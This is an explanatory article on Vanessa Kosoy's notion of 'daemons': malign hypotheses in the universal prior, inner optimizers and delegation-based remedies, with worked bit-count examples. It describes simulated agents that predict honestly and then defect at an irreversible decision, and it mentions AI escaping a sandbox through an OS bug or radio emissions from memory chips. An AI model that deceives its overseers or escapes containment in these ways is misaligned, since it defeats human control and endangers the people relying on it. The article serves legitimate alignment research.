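# Daemons in AI Reasoning: Malign Universal Priors, Inner Optimizers and Kosoy's Proposed Remedies

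## What Kosoy meant by daemons

In AI alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, a daemon is an intelligent agent simulated inside an AI's reasoning whose aims can turn the whole system against those intentions. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, defined the word this way in a 2018 research agenda. An AI that predicts the world must weigh many hypotheses about how the world works, and a sufficiently powerful AI may consider hypotheses so detailed that they include thinking beings. Such a being might work out that an AI is basing predictions on its behavior, and it could then change that behavior to mislead the AI.

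Kosoy's agenda aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, in the hope that safety can follow from proofs about them. It starts from universal reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act in an unknown environment and learn from the results. It builds on this with work on value learning, or how an AI can find out what humans want, and on self-improving AI, to which Kosoy gave low priority. A separate part, "Taming daemons", covers daemons because solving value learning would not eliminate them. Even if designers built the AI's main reasoning process correctly, so that it could acquire human values, a daemon within that process could still steer the system away from those values. Kosoy wanted to formalize this problem and then prove guarantees against it. The 2018 agenda, an informal essay without new theorems, does neither, but it sketches where the proofs might come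 from.

### Cartesian and non-Cartesian daemons

Kosoy classifies daemons by how they affect the outside world. Suppose an AI runs a water treatment plant by reading a pressure gauge and setting the valves. A Cartesian daemon would do its damage through the valve settings, the output the AI's designers intended it to have. The hardware would work and the software would run as its programmers expect, but the daemon would have shaped the hypothesis to which the AI gives most weight. The AI might then wrongly expect that opening the flush valve at noon will do no harm. Kosoy's own example is the acausal attack that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described, in which an agent in another possible universe steers an AI by making it believe it may be in that agent's simulation.

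A non-Cartesian daemon needs a breach in the boundary between the computation and the rest of the universe. It might exploit a physical side effect of the computation, or attack the software from inside by violating one of its layers of abstraction. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes (2021) gives two examples of such unintended outputs. An AI could use an operating system bug to escape its sandbox and send messages over the internet, or it could manipulate its memory chips so that they emit radio signals. The AI at the water plant could do either without moving a valve.

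One daemon could use both routes, so Kosoy's labels strictly apply to mechanisms of attack, not kinds of agent. She separates the mechanisms because they call for different defenses. She proposes encrypting the computation to seal it off from non-Cartesian attacks, and she relies on the same theorems that would guarantee the AI's alignment in general to prevent Cartesian ones. Byrnes considers the legitimate output channel the harder part of the problem. Whether an attack through that channel succeeds depends on how the AI assigns probabilities to hypotheses.

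### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed the standard idealized answer in the 1960s. His universal prior treats every computer program that could produce the observations as a hypothesis, and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, write the probability of a string of bits x as

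M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The programs run on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other. No valid program may be the beginning of a longer valid one, which keeps the weights from summing to more than 1. The predicted probability of a next bit is M of the string with that bit added, divided by M of the string so far. Shorter programs get more weight, so the prior makes Occam's razor precise. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the prior can also be written as a weighted mixture of hypotheses that each assign probabilities, and the arithmetic is easy to follow in that form.

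Suppose the plant's gauge reports 1 for high pressure and 0 for low, and two programs predict its readings. Coin, 100 bits long, gives each value a probability of one half every time. Alternate, 110 bits long, predicts with certainty that high and low take turns. Before any reading, Coin has 2^10, or 1,024, times Alternate's weight because it is ten bits shorter. If the readings do alternate, each one halves Coin's weight and leaves Alternate's unchanged. Ten readings therefore offset Alternate's ten extra bits and make the weights equal, and after twenty Alternate has 1,024 times Coin's weight.

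Another hypothesis, Turncoat, is 130 bits long. It copies Alternate for 999,999 readings and then predicts the opposite. Alternate starts out about a million times more probable than Turncoat, and that ratio doesn't change over those readings, because evidence cannot separate hypotheses that make identical predictions. A malign hypothesis also predicts well until a chosen moment, but it then mispredicts in a way that serves some agent's aims. Turncoat is harmless because it contains all of Alternate plus further instructions, which make it longer. Christiano contends that for a world as complicated as ours, the malign program might be the shorter one.

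A strong theorem supports the universal prior. It measures a forecast's error by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits. On any sequence of data, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any program in it by at most the program's length in bits, ℓ. Sterkenburg proves this in one line. The mixture is a sum, so the probability it gives to the data is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability the program gives, and minus the logarithm of that factor is ℓ. If the true program is among the hypotheses, then not knowing which one it is adds at most about that program's length to the forecaster's total loss, over all of future time.

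The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. If Turncoat were 90 bits long instead of 130, the AI would favor it over Alternate by about a million to one until the millionth reading, and would then give the true reading a probability of about one in a million. That error would add 20 bits to the total loss, well within the 110 that the theorem allows relative to Alternate, and the reading would rule out Turncoat permanently. Such an error is tolerable if the AI only makes forecasts, but perhaps not if it opened a valve because of the forecast.

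Nobody can run the universal prior itself. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can construct a computable sequence that it never learns by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A real AI would have to use some truncated version of the prior, for instance one restricted to programs that finish within a time limit. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, and for any particular sequence a suitable choice can make the difference in program length as large as one likes. So whether a malign program is shorter than an honest one depends on which machine is chosen.

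### Regret, traps and realizability

For agents, the counterpart of excess loss is regret, the difference between the reward an agent can expect and the reward it could have expected if it had known the environment from the start. A regret bound is a proved limit on that difference. If the reward captures what the designers want, such a bound is also, to some extent, an alignment guarantee, which is why Kosoy looks to regret bounds for protection against Cartesian daemons.

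The obstacle is traps, irreversible actions that rule out good performance afterwards. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives a minimal example in its discussion of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which combines the universal prior with planning for maximal reward. In one environment, action A leads forever to a good state and action B to a bad one; in another, the reverse holds. At the plant, these actions could be opening one of two unmarked valves, where one secures the water supply and the other poisons the aquifer. An agent that opens valve A with probability p loses an average share 1−p of the attainable reward if A is the right valve, and a share p if B is. In at least one of these cases it loses half or more, and nothing it observes afterwards can help. So no agent can have a useful regret bound over a class of hypotheses that contains both environments, as the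 class of all computable environments does.

Most regret bounds in the literature assume that there are no traps, or that the learner can start over. Kosoy's alternative is delegation, in which the AI hands a decision to a human advisor when it is too uncertain to act safely. A malign hypothesis would do the most damage at a trap. A forecaster gets another reading a minute later and discards Turncoat, but a daemon trying to cause lasting harm would time the misprediction for a decision that the AI cannot undo.

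Learning theorists also commonly assume realizability, which means that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. The bound on log loss does not strictly need this assumption, because the comparison with each program in the mixture holds on any data. Without it, however, a learner can do nearly as well as its best hypothesis and still be far from right. A physical AI cannot satisfy the assumption, because it must be able to compute with its hypotheses. They therefore have to be simpler than the AI, while the universe contains the AI and much else. Byrnes notes that the problem is circular, since some of the atoms that a true model would have to describe make up the computer that runs the AI. When every hypothesis is false somewhere, an honest one has no guaranteed advantage over a malign one.

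AIXI is also a Cartesian agent, meaning that its hypotheses describe only its own observations and actions, as if it stood outside the world. (In "Cartesian daemon", the adjective instead describes how an attack gets out.) Kosoy objected in a 2023 update that science does not use Occam's razor this way. When physicists call a theory simple, they mean that its equations for particles or fields are simple, not that equations for the color values at points on somebody's retina would be, since those would be extremely complicated.

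A program that starts from physics and must output the plant's gauge readings therefore also needs bridge rules, which specify which events in the universe are the agent's observations. Each bit spent on bridge rules halves the program's weight. A correct hypothesis about our world may have short physical laws but still need long bridge rules to pick out one gauge in one town. Much of the dispute between Christiano and his critics is about whether a malign hypothesis could use shorter bridge rules.

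### The word and the disagreement behind it

The term "daemon" predates Kosoy's use of it. The LessWrong wiki's *Mesa-Optimization* traces a similar idea to a 2003 mailing-list thread by Wei Dai, and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with the page that set out the term, probably in 2016. That page, Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, defines a daemon as an optimizer that arises when some other system is heavily optimized. Humans are daemons of natural selection in this sense, because it optimized DNA until it produced brains with goals of their own. Jessica Taylor came closer to Kosoy's sense in February 2017. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* she imagined an agent that wants a rocket to Neptune and simulates an alien civilization to get a design for one. The design might secretly serve the aliens. Christiano (2018), in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*,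 used "daemon" for a goal-directed agent that predicts well, perhaps because it has realized that only good predictors survive, until other predictions serve it better. He was "pretty convinced" that such daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff's method. In June 2019 Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective. They thought "optimization daemon" was misleading and hoped to replace it, and their term has largely done so since.

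Kosoy's daemon differs from a mesa-optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues insist is the trained network itself and not a subagent that emerges within it. Kosoy's daemon is an agent inside a larger process that may be otherwise sound. In the comments on Kosoy's post, Christiano distinguished upstream from downstream daemons. An upstream daemon pursues something that tends to bring about good performance, as humans pursue food and friendship, which once led reliably to offspring. A downstream daemon performs well because doing so helps it toward some further end. Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely, and much easier to handle because designers can test for them in a wide range of situations. A downstream daemon looks for the first chance to defect unnoticed. The agent behind a malign hypothesis is a downstream daemon.

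The theorists disagree about what causes the problem. If the cause is the universal prior alone, real systems avoid the problem to the extent that they differ from that prior. Wan and Mei argue that they differ less than one might suppose, because training a language model approximates the prior. But the programs in their approximation all run the same trained model with different random seeds, so their result gives no reason to think that rival programs containing agents compete within the network. Kosoy considers the Cartesian standpoint itself a key problem, which would affect all agents that reason only about their own inputs and outputs, whatever prior they use. Yudkowsky, like Hubinger and colleagues, attributes the danger to search, because a process that searches hard enough for a program that performs well may find one with a goal of its own.

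Kosoy does not regard the last of these as a separate problem. When Byrnes wrote that a Bayesian learner seems to leave no room for inner goals, she replied that misaligned inner goals appear as malign hypotheses in the learner's prior. If she is right, a regret bound that defeats malign hypotheses would deal with trained optimizers too. Byrnes doubts that anyone will prove such a bound for highly capable AI. He expects those systems to improve their models of the world through active planning rather than simple Bayesian updates, and he thinks researchers will have to solve the problem of inner goals directly before any proof can succeed.

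## Christiano's argument that the universal prior is malign, and its critics

Turncoat, the toy program that copied an honest program and then failed, was harmless because its instructions to fail made it longer than the program it copied. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano described how a program that only describes a universe could fail at a chosen moment without such instructions. If intelligent beings evolve in that universe, they may decide to supply good predictions for a while and then mislead whoever relies on them.

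### How the attack would work

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020), an exposition of Christiano's argument, lists the kinds of program that could predict what a person types next. The same kinds of program could predict the readings of the pressure gauge at the water plant. A program could simulate the gauge and its surroundings, all of Earth, or the universe from its beginning. The universal prior penalizes length but not running time, so it may well penalize the simulation of the whole universe least, because the universe's initial conditions are simpler than Earth's. But that program still needs long bridge rules to find the gauge. Xu's last candidate simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to reproduce the readings.

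Christiano's case for this last candidate starts from the claim that a universe with life in it can have a very short description. He guesses that a Turing machine, an idealized computer, needs only two to four internal states to run one. Xu estimates the description's length using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He allows 6 bytes for the rules in the most compact programming language, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for a rule about which cell to read. The total is 16 bytes, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable.

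Some inhabitants of such a universe might want to influence other universes. Once they understood their own physics, they would see that a short program describes their universe and that their behavior therefore affects the universal prior. They would search other universes for people who base important decisions on the prior, and work out what those people's sensors record. Then they would write the same record wherever in their own universe a short program is most likely to read it. In a grid that starts with a single live cell, the location of that cell is an obvious choice. As long as the record stayed accurate, their program would gain weight relative to less accurate ones. When an important decision arrived, they would change the record to influence it.

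To explain how a detour through another universe could shorten a program, Xu describes a programming language in which the programmer must type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write a long program in that language is to use one command that switches to ordinary Python and write the rest in Python. The program then loses any safety features of the first language.

### The attack in bits

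Kosoy's 2018 agenda calls the attacker Mu. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. "Earth" is the honest program for the gauge, and "Mu" is the program that describes the attacker's universe.

| Cost in bits | Earth | Mu |
|---|---|---|
| The universe | 400 | 450 |
| Bridge rules or output channel | 300 | 200 |
| Choice of target | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 700 | 670 |

Mu's universe is more complicated than Earth's, so its whole advantage comes from the other rows. Mu can write in the place a program can locate most easily, which the engineers who installed the gauge did not care about. Mu also needs fewer bits to specify the target than Earth's bridge rules, which must distinguish the gauge from everything else in the universe. Mu chooses only among predictions worth corrupting, and 20 bits are enough to pick one out of a million. Christiano calls this reduction the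 "anthropic update".

With a 30-bit advantage, Mu has 2^30, or about a billion, times Earth's weight. As with Turncoat, the readings before the deviation do not change that ratio. Suppose that at noon the AI must decide whether to open the flush valve, which would poison the aquifer. Earth predicts the reading that signals disaster, while Mu predicts a normal one. The AI gives disaster a probability of about one in a billion and opens the valve.

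The AI then incurs about 30 bits of log loss on the true reading and permanently discards Mu. The guarantee limits the AI's total loss to 700 bits more than Earth's. If Earth and Mu were the only programs that fitted the readings, and each predicted with certainty, the AI would have lost about 670 bits before noon. The error would bring the total to 700, so the guarantee does not rule out the error.

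Small changes to the figures reverse the result. If Mu's output channel took 240 bits to specify instead of 200, the odds would favor Earth by about a thousand to one. Christiano agrees that the result depends on such constants. They also vary with the universal machine, and Xu expects attackers to concentrate on users whose machine gives the attackers' universe a short description. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that versions of the prior built on different machines converge as data accumulate. This convergence helps little here, because no data from before noon can distinguish Earth from Mu.

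### Whether the attackers can aim

Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, doubts that Mu could find its output channel. In his model, the simulated universe runs on a machine's work tapes, and the machine writes its predictions to a separate tape that it cannot read. Nothing on the work tapes gives the inhabitants evidence about the output. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0. Inhabitants who build a beacon at a special-looking spot therefore have no reason to think that anyone reads it. At most, they can infer that if someone is simulating them to make predictions, their world's output must have been accurate so far. Their best policy would then be to carry on as before, since deviating would end the simulation.

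Christiano replied that the attackers need not know which program they are in. Many programs share their physics and differ only in the output rule, so the attackers' actions affect all of these programs at once. They can ignore the rules they cannot influence and write to many channels. If some rule turns every 1 into a 0, that program's output fails to match the gauge from the start and the program is ruled out, so a wrong guess wastes effort but does not spoil the attack through other programs. The attack's success depends on whether a random output rule is more likely to pick up a signal designed for easy detection than one particular gauge on Earth, and Christiano thinks it is far more likely to. This seems to answer Cohen's objection in its strict form, because the honest program gets no help in finding its gauge either.

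Most civilizations might also have better things to do than try to influence the prior. Christiano answers that trying takes few resources. Even if a civilization tries with a probability of only 1%, its weight falls by a factor of 100, which is less than 7 bits. In the example, Mu's advantage would shrink from 30 bits to about 23, still more than eight million to one. Cohen objects that a rational agent that gives a goal 1% of its concern does not choose at random to pursue it wholeheartedly one time in a hundred. He suspects that Christiano's story repeatedly replaces the attackers' good judgment with luck, a few bits at a time. Christiano replies that randomizing is only one strategy for agents who want this influence, and he expects them to find better ones.

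Cohen also proposed a harmless competitor, a program that searches possible worlds directly for data that important decisions depend on and reproduces those data. It contains nobody who could decide to deviate. He guessed that this program would take 30 bits and the attack 96, though neither he nor Christiano derived these numbers. The 96 bits covered the emergence of life, an output that had not yet begun, a correct guess about the channel, and the decisions to copy and later to deviate. Cohen lowered the total to 81 during the exchange. Christiano thought it extremely likely that a pattern built to be found is easier to specify than "an important prediction". He also said that Cohen's 20 bits for the two decisions meant that only one civilization in a million would try, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

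### More data and better feedback

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who reviewed Xu's post, thought the guarantee should count for more. It implies that agents inside the prior who use their predictions for anything except accuracy must eventually lose their influence, so training the predictor for long enough before relying on it should suffice. He found exceptions where the world contains the predictor or reacts to its outputs, as it does for AIXI. He concluded that malignity comes from the relation between the prior and its environment, and that it will disappear once theorists know how to model agents that are part of the world they reason about.

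Christiano replied that malign agents can wait for an important decision on which no feedback will arrive in time. He accepted that malignity would not matter if the user got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from mistakes. Wentworth welcomed this framing, though he thought catastrophes were less central than Christiano did. In his view, designers must be able to tell which answer is right for any class of decisions that a malign agent could recognize. A million ordinary readings are not enough if Mu can recognize the decision at noon.

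### Reasoning about a prior that nobody can compute

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a different problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Beings inside a program could influence the universal prior, but they can only run computable procedures, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses it or work out which predictions would serve their own ends. They could study people who use a practical approximation, but they could not influence it, because a practical method would favor programs that give answers quickly, and a program that must first evolve a civilization is very slow.

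One commenter answered that manipulation does not require a full simulation. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will choose among its advisers and exploit that guess without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist replied that an idealization sometimes omits what determines the result, as when a calculation of airflow ignores the thin layer of air next to a wing. The commenter responded that chess programs play well even when they treat the later moves in a line as random. Nobody in the discussion produced a formal model, so it remains open whether rough reasoning would be good enough for an attack.

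nostalgebraist also asked who the victims would be. If everyone is a computable being trying to work out which universe they are in, a civilization that corrupts the prior makes the same trouble for itself, and all of them have reason to refrain. Another commenter's answer was that the attack needs a naive victim, an AI that calculates where it probably is and acts on the result without considering that someone might have manipulated it.

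### Kosoy's three conditions

Kosoy thinks it is a mistake to blame Solomonoff's method. In her review of Xu's post, she tells the story of a being who wakes without memories among wizards, who have summoned her as the Holy One to save their world. The being soon masters the laws of that world, but they don't explain why she is the Holy One rather than a milkmaid. To find out, she develops what Kosoy calls metacosmology, the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what its civilizations want. She discovers that many of these civilizations would simulate a world like hers from the Holy One's point of view, so that the Holy One will conclude that she is in a simulation. She decides that this is why she is the Holy One, and sets out to serve the simulators.

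Kosoy extracts three conditions for the attack from this argument. The AI must prefer simple explanations, be a Cartesian agent, and reason well enough to estimate what simulators want. Every powerful learner needs some preference for simplicity. The Cartesian standpoint matters because malign hypotheses win by needing fewer bits to specify bridge rules. An AI can meet all three conditions with a neural network, or with a speed prior, which penalizes slow programs. It need not run Mu's universe if it can infer in outline what Mu would do. Kosoy considers it very dangerous to count on an AI being too weak for metacosmology, because that protection would vanish as the AI improved.

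She offers this as an informal picture and leaves the formal analysis for later. In the discussion, Christiano was less worried about realistic systems. He argued that a predictor whose hypotheses contain minds much smarter than itself is using its computing power badly, and that designers have other reasons to avoid that. Kosoy replied that inferring what an attacker would do need not waste computing power. Another reader could not imagine being more than 95% sure of any metacosmological argument. Kosoy asked him to suppose that metacosmology explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. Under her conditions, the argument no longer depends on the uncomputable prior, but it now depends mostly on the third condition, and nobody has shown that metacosmology could yield estimates definite enough to act on.

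### The argument without Solomonoff

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, reaches a similar conclusion using Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. In his example, humanity asks a superintelligent Oracle whether its president will, in ten years, approve of having gone to war with an alien neighbor or of having given in to its demands. An ordinary forecast favors war. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at a pivotal moment takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulated cases for each real one. It also estimates that the aliens' values are more common among possible simulators than human values are. In a simulation, the president will therefore probably approve of having given in, so the Oracle forecasts that outcome.

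Matolcsi finds two faults in this arrangement. The Oracle's evidence about its own situation differs from everyone else's, since a poor farmer on the border has little reason to think anyone would simulate him. More importantly, the humans asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. A decision in the real universe affects vastly more than the same decision in a brief simulation, so it can be right to act as if the world is real while believing that it probably is not. On this account, the universal prior's only role is to weigh simulations against real cases when the universe is infinite and they can't simply be counted.

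Kosoy had already explained, in a reply to Christiano's original post, why weighing by importance might not protect an AI. The remedy works if the AI knows what it values, but an AI that has to learn its values by watching people is open to attack while it learns. Mu can lead it to believe that the person it is watching is a "muman", a being that passes for human but has Mu's values. Christiano agreed that something like the universal prior plays a part in every credible proposal for learning human values.

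Several readers objected that simulators might want anything, so the thought of being in a simulation favors no particular action. Matolcsi answered that a superintelligence could probably learn something about how simulators' values are distributed, and that even a little knowledge would be enough to favor some actions over others. He argued that simulators, whatever their other aims, would share an interest in humanity handing power to an AI that works out what simulators want and serves them. He doubts that any of this will matter in the near future.

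### Wei Dai's argument and Wyeth's partial change of mind

Cole Wyeth used to think there was no attack to worry about. If the universal prior took the possibility of a simulation seriously, then so should we. He reconsidered in April 2025, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, which also quotes an argument by Wei Dai. Dai imagines two universes with the same laws. In Predictoria someone uses the universal prior, and in Adversaria a civilization builds physical replicas of Predictoria with hidden nanobots that can intervene at crucial moments. If K stands for the length of the shortest description, the two programs have these lengths:

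Real Predictoria: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions, given the laws) + K(pointer to the planet)

Replica: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions, given the laws) + K(pointer to the replica)

The laws take the same number of bits to specify in both, and Adversaria's technology adds none because it develops from the starting conditions. A replica might therefore have about as much weight as the original, and Dai supposes that Adversaria can run a trillion of them. Wyeth denies that this multiplies the weight by a trillion, because singling out one replica among a trillion can take an additional 40 bits, which would cancel the gain.

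The point about Cartesian agents changed Wyeth's mind. Solomonoff's method does not assume that it is running on a computer. Under its assumptions, its observations might come from the inside of a star, so a benign hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot or a brain. Adversaria avoids most of those bits because it only simulates decision makers. A human would not be surprised that the observations come from a robot or a brain, since anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it. Wyeth compares the prior's reasoning to that of a dualist who thinks he was so unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock that he infers a thinking creator.

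Wyeth is unsure whether the bits saved outweigh the bits needed to describe Adversaria, and he sees further obstacles. Adversaria must be simple, yet evolve life fairly early, because a pointer to a very late moment may be long. Xu is less troubled by this, since some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Adversaria's inhabitants must have computing power to spare and care a great deal about other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rival attackers who want different things. Xu suggests that a hundred rivals could each intervene with a probability of 1%, but Wyeth doubts that rivals in different computable universes can reason about one another well enough to agree on anything. It must also be possible to reason about Adversaria from within Predictoria.

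The attackers' influence may also shrink over time. In the worked example Mu's advantage never shrinks before noon, because Mu deviates only once, at a fixed moment. Wyeth considers all the simulations that might deviate at some moment, and each important moment that passes without a deviation eliminates some of them. Moments with short descriptions also become rarer, because there are only so many short descriptions. Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody is going to intervene, though fear of an intervention could influence its decisions for many years before that. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice". He does not know whether the argument applies to the approximations that a real robot would use.

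## Kosoy's remedies and how far they have got

In 2018 Kosoy claimed that the regret bounds that align an AI would also control Cartesian daemons. Traps can rule out any useful regret bound for an agent that has nobody to ask, so she gives the agent an advisor.

### Delegation

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a regret bound for such an agent. In each round the agent either acts or lets an advisor choose the action, in which case it sees both the choice and the result. The theorem assumes that the advisor is "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and in every situation has a probability greater than ε of taking a best long-term action. This standard is low enough that, where all actions are safe, even an advisor who chooses at random can meet it, so an agent that always delegated might do badly.

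The agent starts with N equally probable hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds and how the advisor behaves. At the start of each time interval, it picks a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses and delegates to the advisor if the advisor would never take that action under one of them. The check works because a sane advisor never enters a trap, so an action that the advisor might take under every hypothesis is safe. The agent permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, which keeps far-fetched hypotheses from forcing it to delegate forever.

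The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, so it looks about 1/(1−γ) rounds ahead. If γ is close enough to 1 and the designers choose η and the intervals well, the regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

C · (N^6 · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(1/4).

Here C is a constant, A is the number of actions, and t measures how much harm a recoverable mistake can do. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound shrinks by a factor of ten, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. The bound is much more sensitive to N. A million hypotheses, as many as 20 bits can distinguish, multiply the bound by about a billion, and compensating for that would take a horizon of roughly 10^36 rounds. The theorem also applies only to finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. The universal prior has infinitely many hypotheses with unequal weights, so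 the theorem does not cover Mu, and Kosoy's claims about Mu extend it informally.

### Mu and the confidence threshold

In that extension, the AI at the water plant delegates when Earth and Mu diverge. Mu pushes the AI to open the flush valve at noon, so a sane operator might open it under Mu but never under Earth. The AI therefore hands the decision to the operator, who leaves the valve shut, and the AI discards Mu.

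One refusal rules out Mu if Mu predicts with certainty that the operator will open the valve. If Mu gives this a probability of 10%, each refusal reduces Mu's weight by a tenth, and the AI needs about 33 refusals to cancel a lead of 5 bits. The AI keeps delegating in the meantime, so the aquifer is safe. Making Mu's simulated operator behave exactly like the real one would not defeat the test, because Mu would then also imply that the operator never opens the valve.

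All this works only if Earth's weight stays above the threshold η. Suppose that η is 1% and that only Earth and Mu still fit the readings. If Mu leads by 5 bits, it has 32 times Earth's weight. Earth keeps about 3%, so the AI delegates. With the 30-bit lead of the worked example, Earth keeps only about a billionth, and the AI discards it before noon. No remaining hypothesis forbids opening the valve, so the AI opens it. A threshold below one in a billion would keep Earth in consideration, but one term in Kosoy's bound grows with 1/η², and lowering η that far would multiply the term by more than 100 trillion.

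Kosoy acknowledged in 2018 that the attack might still succeed if Mu made its hypothesis overwhelmingly more likely than Earth's. She told Daniel Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), that the lead might be a hundred bits. With that lead, the AI would be practically certain that it was in a simulation, and this form of delegation would give no protection.

### What the advisor has to know

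Jessica Taylor raised other objections in the comments on the 2018 agenda. She thought delegation gave up on long-term predictions because nobody can test them easily. Kosoy replied that delegation does this only where traps make testing impossible. In those cases, the AI has to rely on what it has learned from the advisor, which amounts to human judgment.

Taylor also asked why anyone should expect the advisor to stay sane while working alongside a powerful AI. If the AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't understand reactors, the advisor cannot safely take over. Kosoy accepted the problem and proposed a diary in which the advisor writes down the reasoning behind each action. Since the AI takes only actions that the advisor might have taken, it must keep the diary too. An advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors,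 so the AI would have to write one. Taylor said this was essentially the same as transparency. Kosoy agreed that one could call it that, but said that here it follows from the learning method and needs no separate technique. She added the idea to her agenda as something that deserved formal analysis.

The agenda lists further gaps. The advisor must be ready to take over at any moment, which is unrealistic if the AI acts quickly. Grouping many actions into one long decision would add an exponential penalty to the regret bound. The advisor must also get its knowledge of traps from somewhere. Kosoy suggested that humanity has survived partly because its environment rarely lets a small group lead everyone into a trap. Taylor answered that people avoid some traps by thinking, as when they restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. She did not expect learning theory to directly produce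 an algorithm that anyone would be happy to trust with big decisions.

A reader of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* made a similar point about a later version of delegation, which still requires people to estimate their chances of success accurately. Better mathematics cannot remove this kind of assumption, because whether it holds depends on the advisor.

### Counting the questions

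In 2021 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda presented a related result about an AI that learns to imitate a human. Their learner keeps many models of the human, acts only where the models agree, and otherwise asks the human. It therefore never acts when the true model disagrees. The discussion that followed was about how often it would have to ask.

Kosoy sketched a limit on the number of questions needed when the human always responds to the same situation in the same way. It depends on the ratio of the malign hypotheses' combined weight to the weight of the true one. Suppose Mu's weight is spread over many programs that each weigh as much as Earth and deviate at different moments. Each question eliminates at least one of them. If Mu leads Earth by 5 bits, there can be 32 such programs and so about 32 questions. A 30-bit lead allows for about a billion.

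Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for Bayesian predictors and predictable humans. For humans whose behavior is partly random, he expected the limit to grow with the square of the ratio, because a malign hypothesis could then shift the probabilities only slightly. But he gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. Kosoy conceded the point. She had overlooked how much complexity a simulation hypothesis can save on bridge rules by explaining why the AI is in a position worth attacking.

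Christiano was also concerned about the amount of computation required. Training a neural network is like searching for the single best hypothesis, and the trained network runs only that one. An AI that also ran every hypothesis with a possible veto would need more computation for each prediction, again in proportion to the ratio. One suggestion in the discussion was to train a single network with a reward that is slightly positive for accurate predictions, strongly negative for badly overconfident ones, and zero for asking. Another participant objected that the trained network might not pursue this reward, which is the original problem of inner optimizers.

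Kosoy proposed training a population of networks or, for each prediction, training a rival that predicts the opposite and comparing how easily the two learn. She also noted that Mu must have found the hypothesis that describes Earth, so an efficient method of finding it exists. Christiano doubted that this helps designers, who have to search a vast space of hypotheses, while Mu may only need to reason about a short list.

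### Changing the prior

A different prior might reduce Mu's lead. In 2018 Kosoy suggested counting the AI's own source code as a single unit of description, however long it is. A program for Earth could then find the gauge by searching for the computer that runs this code. If describing the search took 60 bits instead of the 300 for bridge rules, Earth's total would fall from 700 bits to 460.

Mu might gain the same discount, since it runs the same code in its simulation. Suppose its output channel also fell to 60 bits and it no longer needed the 20 bits for choosing a target. Its total would then be 510 bits, 50 more than Earth's, so Earth would lead. The discount can therefore work even when Mu shares it, because it removes the part of the description in which Mu had its advantage. It would fail if Mu's universe were simpler than Earth's by enough bits, or if Mu's copy of the code were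 much easier to single out. Kosoy did not calculate the effect, and these figures, like the original ones, are illustrative.

Kosoy's 2021 proposal combines simplicity with ease of computation. It first draws a hypothesis from Solomonoff's prior, and this hypothesis supplies the physics. It then draws a number n from a distribution that often gives large values, builds a random machine with n internal states, and passes the hypothesis's output through that machine. The machine supplies the bridge rules, which can now be long if they are easy to compute. Kosoy expected this to remove Mu's advantage, because every hypothesis is allowed long bridge rules.

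Christiano had tried something similar, but found that a giant universe could perform every possible computation and the bridge rules could then pick out the convenient one. Kosoy answered that her version heavily penalizes this trick, because a random machine with m states has only about an m^(−n) chance of containing the structure needed to hide an n-bit program. For a 100-bit program and a million states, the penalty is about 2,000 bits instead of 100. By the same arithmetic, correct bridge rules are also heavily penalized if only one particular machine can supply them. The proposal therefore seems to need many different machines that would all read the gauge correctly. Kosoy thought she could turn the idea into a theorem, but offered only a sketch.

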